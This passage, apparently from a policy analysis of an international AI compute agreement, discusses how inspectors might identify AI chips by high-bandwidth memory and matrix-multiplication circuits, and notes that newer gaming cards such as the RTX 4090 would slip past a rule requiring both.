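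The same gap would remain for gaming cards made after the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors recognize AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory beside the processor, and by their matrix-multiplication circuits. Recent gaming cards have the circuits but use a cheaper kind of memory, so a rule that required both features would not identify them as AI chips. The RTX 4090 does about 330 TFLOP/s in FP16, a third of an H100's speed and more than twice an RTX 3090's. If negotiators exempted gaming cards to avoid counting the old ones, they would also exempt these newer ones.
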